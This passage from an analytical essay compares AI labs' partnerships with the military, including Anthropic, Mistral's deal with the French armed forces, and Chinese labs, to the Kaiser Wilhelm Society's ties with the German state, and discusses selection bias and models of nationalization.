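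Unlike the Society, the labs have made explicit promises, so staff and journalists can check what a lab does against what it promised. The Society never published a list of military projects it would refuse, so nobody could show that it had broken its word. Yet such promises can become part of the exchange between lab and state, because a government that buys from a lab known for caution gains some of its reputation. Officials can also demand that a lab drop specific promises, as Hegseth did when he told Anthropic to delete its last two limits.

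The last difference outweighs all the others in any moral judgment. The Nazi regime aimed at conquest and genocide, and some of the Society's scientists took part. The US government has no such aims, and a lab that sells it target-recognition software is not heading toward taking part in genocide.

The comparison still supports a narrower lesson. The Society built its ties with the army under a republic and kept them under Hitler. A lab that accepts a partnership because it trusts the present government should remember that the next government will inherit the contract and the installed models.

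### The cases historians choose

Historians are drawn to institutions whose dealings with the state ended badly, because such cases leave victims, trials and demands for an explanation. Suppose 100 institutes took state money and 20 ended up serving serious wrongdoing. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 80, anyone who reads all their books will find that 75% of the cases in them ended badly, although the true share is 20%.

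The same bias can make self-mobilization look like a cause of disaster. Suppose 60% of the institutes in each group had approached the government before it approached them. About 9 of the 15 well-studied disasters would then have started with an offer from the institute, and readers would see a pattern, even though institutes that made offers were no more likely to end badly than those that waited. Researchers could discover this only by studying the neglected 80.

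The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because institutions guard embarrassing files. Several German companies and banks obstructed historical research on the Nazi period until almost the end of the twentieth century. Ash had no access to the Max Planck Society's files on reunification and relied heavily on its annual reports. Some partnerships may look harmless only because they have escaped scrutiny.

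Historians could get a fairer sample by choosing institutes without regard to how they turned out. They could take every institute that a government funded in a given year, including the unremarkable ones, add those that turned money down, and follow them all for 20 years. The sample would need to cover democracies as well as dictatorships. For each institute, they would record who made the first offer, which limits the institute had already stated, and what became of those limits.

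Existing work covers part of this. The Society's institutes, which ranged from brain research to leather, form a small sample with varied results. *Politics and science in wartime* (Sachse and Walker, 2005) collects comparisons with other countries, including one of international science congresses in Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Cold War America. Such studies can show whether German scientists were unusual, but the collection still starts from the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, so it only partly corrects the bias.

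The most useful case to add would be an institution that took state money and kept its limits, and the postwar Max Planck Society comes closest. Its president, Otto Hahn, argued against secrecy in research and for the responsibility of the individual scientist in a 1950 speech that Ash quotes. In April 1957, when the West German government wanted nuclear weapons for its army, Hahn and 17 colleagues declared that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons, and the Society kept its public funding.

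This is still only a partial counterexample, because the 18 signed as individuals and did not bind the Society. West Germany had also promised its allies in 1954 that it would not manufacture nuclear weapons, so the scientists were mostly refusing work that their government could not offer them.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

Present-day cases outside the United States are less prone to this bias because they have not yet had time to end well or badly. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral AI, France's leading AI lab. The agreement also lets affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). It lasts three years (Army Recognition, *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*).

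Mistral already holds the view that the Pentagon tried to impose on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP in May that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business," in an interview carried by Space War. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) does not cover models that customers run on their own infrastructure, so an army that runs them this way is bound only by its contract and the law. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) likewise treats the laws of war, the constitution and French legislation as the only rules for military operations, including those that use AI.

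France therefore seems to have obtained terms close to "any lawful use" without an ultimatum. This adds to the American evidence by suggesting that a lab may let the state set the limits even when nobody threatens it.

Mistral meets at least two parts of the test for self-mobilization. Defense brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue, a substantial return, and the company could presumably have declined the work. It may also meet a third, since *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes joint work with the ministry on robotics and embedded systems, but a lab might have pursued both for civilian customers anyway. The public record does not show who proposed the partnership.

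Mensch also told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. His worry is reasonable, given what Washington did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, but his company sells an alternative. Because he was speaking to an inquiry, his testimony is also weak evidence of an unprompted offer.

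Mensch's remark about usage sounds like what Mehrtens called irresponsible purity, but he does not claim to be above politics. He is open about whom his company serves and leaves the rest to the state. Pope Leo XIV called for the disarmament of AI in an encyclical in May. The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* reported that Mensch publicly disagreed, saying that Europe has threatening adversaries and that "we do need to have our own capabilities".

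All of this evidence comes from announcements, policies and interviews. The contract is not public, and no one has reported a disagreement between Mistral and the ministry over a limit. The French case therefore can't show what happens to a safety commitment under pressure.

### Chinese labs and their state

The evidence for China is even thinner. An essay in the Cairo Review describes "state steering", in which officials guide private labs through data rules, model registration, government purchasing and access to computing power. Officials have little need to seize a lab when they can influence it in so many ways. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. According to the essay, Anthropic, by contrast, has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency.

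That is one commentator's judgment of a secretive system. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, an accusation that outsiders also have no good way to check.

Even if a Chinese lab volunteered, outsiders could not easily tell whether it acted from enthusiasm or fear, because it needs officials' approval to release its models. Planck's motives for writing to the war minister are similarly hard to judge.

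China is a better test of another of Mehrtens' findings, that the state compromises too. Chinese policy documents stress pay, job mobility and support for private firms. The Cairo Review takes this as a sign that Beijing knows heavy control could drive away the engineers it depends on. If so, even a government with great power to compel experts has reasons to bargain with them.

### Where the partnerships could lead

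Self-mobilization mainly describes how a partnership begins. Two other models deal more with its outcome and give the state a larger role.

In soft nationalization, a government gains control of private labs without buying them, through many small measures. The Cairo Review predicts three stages. Officials first learn what the labs are doing, through reporting rules and tests. They then require permission for some activities, such as releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills. Finally, they draw the labs into secret development work and claim priority for the government's needs. A formal takeover would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

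Much of the first stage is already in place. The export order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June looks like an improvised version of the second stage. The government has also bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump has shown interest in taking stakes in AI labs. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization".

Some supporters of outright public ownership see it as a rescue. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives have already co-opted both companies. Under their proposal, if investors abandoned the companies, the government would turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

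Anthropic's record share sale came three months after the essay appeared, so investors have not abandoned the company. The proposal also has a drawback that Schneier and Sanders don't discuss. A private lab can refuse a government's demand, even if it suffers for refusing, but a government-owned lab would have no independent power to hold the government to a usage limit. Congress would have to write the limits into law before the transfer, or officials could remove them.

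Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. Allied governments could then object to a use of the models that the US government wanted, though they might want it too.

| | Self-mobilization | Soft nationalization | Public ownership |
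|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually moves first | The lab | Officials, often after an incident | Congress or the president |
| Who sets the limits on use | The lab, with the state's wishes in mind | The lab, subject to officials' approval | The state |
| What the lab does when pressure eases | Moves closer to the government | Takes back some of its freedom | Whatever its owner decides |

Knowing who moved first, the first row, would settle the matter, but outsiders seldom can tell. They can more easily observe what a lab does when pressure eases, a test that Planck's "tree in the wind" failed. AI labs would face the same test if a court canceled Anthropic's remaining designation or a new administration dropped its demand that labs allow any lawful use. If labs then restored the limits they had given up, government pressure would better explain the earlier changes, whereas self-mobilization would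 be the better explanation if they kept loosening limits and offering new services.

Public ownership is easier to recognize. A company is publicly owned if the government can dismiss its chief executive, so a small government stake without voting rights would not count.

So far the dates suggest that one process led into the other. Labs had loosened most of their military limits by early 2025, and officials began to use their strongest forms of pressure in 2026, when the labs had become useful enough to be worth controlling. This reading would be weaker if it turned out that officials had made private requests earlier.

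There has been little chance to see what labs do when pressure eases. After the June export order ended, Anthropic continued its lawsuits against the government and signed a new deal with its civilian agencies. A company recovering its independence might have done both, but so might one trying to repair its relationship with the government.
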